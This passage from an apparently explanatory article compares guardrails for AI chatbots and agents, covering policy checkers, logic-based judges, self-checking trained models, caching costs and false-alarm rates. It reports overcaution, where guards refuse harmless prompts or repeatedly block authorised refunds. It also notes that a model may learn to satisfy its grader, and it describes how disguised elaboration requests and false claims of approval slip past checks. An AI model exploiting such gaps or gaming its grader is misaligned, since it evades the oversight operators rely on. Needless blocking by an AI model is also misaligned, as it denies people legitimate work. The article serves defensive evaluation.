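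Reading the dialogue prevented a few more prohibited actions, but it made the agents noticeably less useful. Tool-Guard never permanently blocked an authorised call, but it can't enforce a rule about what the customer said. An operator could use code to enforce every rule that can be checked against the database and keep the language model for rules that depend on the conversation. The model would then have fewer chances to block legitimate work.

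This division suits a store better than a general chatbot. The store's records show who owns an account and which refunds staff have approved, so a guard can reject a false claim without judging the customer's honesty. A general chatbot asked to draft a bank notice usually has no record of who works for the bank.

The benchmark results are also a reason not to rely on the agent's own memory of the rules. Agents failed more often, 56.3% of the time on average, when the same customer had first completed an unrelated legitimate task. Resending the full policy just before the prohibited request didn't help the two agents tested this way, which failed 50.4% of the time without the reminder and 51.3% with it. In a more forceful version of this test, Policy-Guard lowered GPT-5.6's failure rate from 56.9% to 44.7%. Some of that drop occurred because the agent handed more customers to a human before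 the prohibited request came up, and the scoring excludes those conversations.

### Separating the facts from the rules

A language model that applies a written policy has to decide what is true of the text, such as whether it contains working instructions, and then how the policy applies to those facts. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives these two jobs to different programs.

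A language model reads the user's prompt and the draft reply and answers a series of true-or-false questions, such as whether the request is harmful. The system takes the probabilities that the model assigns to the words "True" and "False" and rescales them to add up to 1:

probability that a statement is true = P(True) ÷ (P(True) + P(False))

A logic program then combines these probabilities according to the rules. If any rule about unsafe help scores above 0.5, the chatbot refuses or rewrites its draft. If none does, but a rule about needless refusal scores above 0.5, the chatbot answers more helpfully. Otherwise it sends the draft unchanged. Because the system records every probability, an operator can trace a wrong verdict to a misread fact or a badly written rule.

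Under one of the example rules, a reply is unsafe if the request is harmful and the reply contains harmful instructions. Suppose the model gives these two conditions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. If the program treats them as independent, the rule scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the system intervenes. For "expand the second section", the first probability might be only 0.1. Even if the second is 0.95, the rule scores just 0.095, and the draft goes through. An operator who expects elaboration requests would need to use a rule that depends on the reply alone or give the model the earlier conversation when it assesses the request.

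The team tested the system on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and 200 that are harmful. All four versions used Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, and a different model graded the results.

| Version | Harmless prompts refused or needlessly limited | Harmful prompts that got harmful help | Average time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 2.0% | 22.0% | 12 seconds |
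| Policy added to the prompt | 33.2% | 0.0% | 15 seconds |
| A language model judges the reply | 5.2% | 6.0% | 33 seconds |
| PL-Guard | 14.4% | 0.5% | 30 seconds |

PL-Guard let through one harmful reply out of 200, compared with 12 for the ordinary judge, but it refused or limited almost three times as many harmless prompts. A stricter judge might have produced a similar tradeoff, so the comparison doesn't show that logic programs are more accurate than judges. Adding the policy to the prompt took little extra compute and stopped every harmful reply, but it worsened the answers to a third of the harmless prompts. The test used only single-message prompts, so it provides little evidence about documents that users build up over several turns.

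### Models that check their own draft

A developer can train the chatbot to check itself instead of adding a separate checker. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a short summary of the answer they would give, then an analysis of whether that answer breaks a safety policy, and then the final reply, which is all the user sees. The reasoning is that a disguised request may look innocent until the model starts to answer it, which is also true of many elaboration requests.

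The team built about 80,000 training examples. A model without safety training supplied the harmful answers, and another model explained which policy each one broke. A second version added reinforcement learning, with rewards for safe summaries and safe replies. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on harmful questions, asked plainly and in seven disguised forms, along with two measures of the training's downsides.

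| Version | Safe replies to harmful questions | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Average score on maths, coding and general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.1% | 93.6% | 61.9% |
| Original model with Llama Guard 3 checking afterwards | 78.1% | 93.6% | 61.6% |
| Trained on the examples | 90.5% | 97.2% | 59.8% |
| Trained with reinforcement learning | 99.3% | 99.2% | 57.6% |

Llama Guard 3 both graded the safety results and supplied the safety reward for the last version, so that version may have learned to satisfy this particular grader. But a different grader rated 99.6% of its replies safe. Unlike PL-Guard, the trained models also refused fewer harmless prompts, though they lost a few points on general ability. As few as 500 examples gave results comparable to the full set.

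On ordinary maths questions, the extra writing made one model take 1.33 times as long, so Cao and colleagues trained an adaptive version that skips the check on normal questions. It was about as fast as the original model and roughly as safe on their tests. But "expand the second section" looks like a normal question, so the adaptive version might skip the check when the operator needs it. The summary, which is one to five sentences long, could also omit what makes a request harmful. For example, "a longer second section with exact amounts" leaves out the amounts that make the section dangerous.

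*SafeBehavior* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process that requires no training. The chatbot first summarises the user's intent and stops if it judges that intent harmful. Otherwise it reviews its own reply, gives a confidence score, and accepts, refuses or revises the reply. Revising uncertain replies is close to the "narrow" option in the full check. But Cao and colleagues argue that models need training in the policy before they can check against it reliably. In their tests on two kinds of attack, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini gave safe replies 76% and 80% of the time when told to reflect on safety, compared with 93% for the small Llama model trained on the examples.

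### What checking every turn costs

Suppose a conversation has 20 turns of 500 tokens each. One check at the end reads 10,000 tokens. A check that rereads the conversation at every turn reads 500 tokens, then 1,000, and so on up to 10,000:

500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 500 × 210 = 105,000 tokens

Over 20 turns of equal length, a checker that rereads the whole conversation at every turn processes 10.5 times as much text as one that reads each turn once. For n turns the ratio is (n + 1) ÷ 2, so doubling the length of a conversation roughly quadruples the amount of text the checker processes. A 2,000-token policy adds another 40,000 tokens over 20 turns if the checker rereads it each time.

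Storing earlier computations (caching), as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, removes most of the repetition. The 20 turns then require processing 10,000 new tokens, plus a smaller amount of computation to consult the stored text. Chatterji and colleagues point out that their true-or-false questions can also share a cache, because they all concern the same prompt and reply.

A checker can normally reuse stored computations only up to the first word that changes, so the order of the text matters. If the current document came first and the user changed its second paragraph, the checker would have to reprocess everything after the change. An operator can avoid this by putting the rules first, the conversation next and the current document last. If the document is 1,500 tokens long, the checker then has to process 2,000 tokens afresh each turn, or 40,000 over the conversation.

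A cascade can also reduce the cost. If a cheap first stage sends one in ten turns, spaced evenly through the conversation, to the full check, the full check reads about 10,500 tokens on average even without a cache. The first stage has to read the replies as well as the requests. Another option is a smaller checker. When Kang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.4 mini as the verifier, the cost per run fell by about 13%, and the share of airline tasks completed correctly in all four attempts fell from 58% to 52%.

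### False alarms over a long conversation

Checking more often also gives the system more chances to be wrong. If each check has a false-positive rate f and the errors are independent, the share of harmless conversations with at least one false alarm in n turns is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

At a rate of 0.5% per turn, the checks would interrupt 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%, of 20-turn conversations. A single final check with the same rate would interrupt 0.5%. To keep interruptions to 1% of 20-turn conversations, the operator would need a rate of about 0.05% per turn.

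Errors in one conversation probably aren't independent, because each check rereads much of the same text. If a novelist's poisoning scene sets off the checker once, it will probably do so again. In the extreme case, 0.5% of conversations would trigger a false alarm at every turn and the rest never would. Fewer people would be affected, but the product would be useless to them. Whatever the pattern, a rate of 0.5% per turn can't interrupt more than 10% of 20-turn conversations.

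The language-model guard in *TACT-Bench* did far worse than 0.5%. It made about one check per legitimate conversation and permanently blocked an authorised call in 8.1% of them. These were sensitive requests such as refunds and account recovery, so the rate should be lower for ordinary editing. Still, an operator would need a much more accurate checker before running one at every turn of every chat. Even if the system only asked questions, the bank employee would notice if it queried her text several times in an afternoon.

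### Vague rules

A checker can apply "do not ask for a password" by reading the text, but "do not help users mislead people" requires a judgement about what counts as misleading, and two checkers may disagree about an advertisement or a polite excuse. Longer definitions helped language models agree in Berlin and Swanda's tests, but adding detail doesn't always reduce errors. When Chatterji and colleagues increased the number of true-or-false statements in their policy from 4 to 16, harmful replies fell from 2.0% to 0.5% and needless refusals from 16.4% to 14.4%. Adding eight more statements changed neither figure.

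A rule can also state its requirement clearly but leave unclear what counts as proof that it was met. In one legitimate *TACT-Bench* task, the store had already approved a refund, and an entry in the customer's profile recorded the approval. Under the policy, such an entry counts as the record of a completed review. Policy-Guard found the entry and accepted it as valid, but still blocked the refund three times because it required separate proof of the review. The agent eventually passed the customer to a human. Stating in the checklist that the entry is sufficient proof might have prevented this.

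Checklists can make a checker stricter without making it much more accurate. With Claude Opus 4.8 as both agent and guard, adding the checklist only slightly reduced the share of attempts that ended in failure for the agent, from 26.5% to 25.3%. It nearly doubled the share of legitimate tasks in which the guard permanently blocked an authorised call, from 4.3% to 8.2%. Kang and colleagues found that the effect varied by model. Compared with the policy alone, a checklist made GPT-5.4 block fewer calls, and made Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro block more.

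Translating the policy into code avoids inconsistent readings, but the programmer still has to choose one reading. If the programmer turns "customers must agree to the new price" into a test for the word "yes", the program will reject a customer who writes "that's fine". A mathematical proof that the program follows its rules wouldn't reveal this mistake, because the programmer made it when translating the policy into those rules.

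### Errors that the model and the checker share

A second check is most useful when it fails in different cases from the first. Suppose a chatbot drafts something harmful in 10% of harmful conversations. If the checker's errors are independent of the chatbot's and it misses 10% of those drafts, 1% of the conversations end with a harmful reply. If it misses half of the drafts because both models lack the same piece of knowledge, 5% do.

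PolicyGuard's tests give some indirect evidence on this. In one variant, the agent reviewed its own proposed call, using the same policy and checklist as the separate verifier. Without any check, GPT-5.4 got 23 of the 50 airline tasks right all four times, compared with 25 when it reviewed itself and 29 with a separate verifier. The verifier was also GPT-5.4, so a separate instance of the same model with a narrower job apparently catches mistakes that self-review misses. The experiment doesn't measure how many mistakes the agent and verifier had in common, or whether a verifier from another developer would have caught more.

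Drafting and checking probably share the most errors when a model is trained to check its own drafts, since the same weights do both jobs. If the model has not learned that mixing two chemicals is dangerous, it will write the recipe and then approve it. A checker from another developer may catch the mistake, though models trained on similar text may have similar gaps.

The checker also reads the same conversation as the chatbot, so the same false statement can mislead both. PolicyGuard instructs its verifier to trust tool results over users' claims. In tests where the conversation contained false claims of approval or identity, the guarded agent still refused correctly in all four runs on 88% to 96% of tasks, compared with 67% to 75% for the unguarded one. Program rules that read only the database can't be misled by the dialogue, but they can enforce only the parts of a policy for which the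 operator has reliable records.
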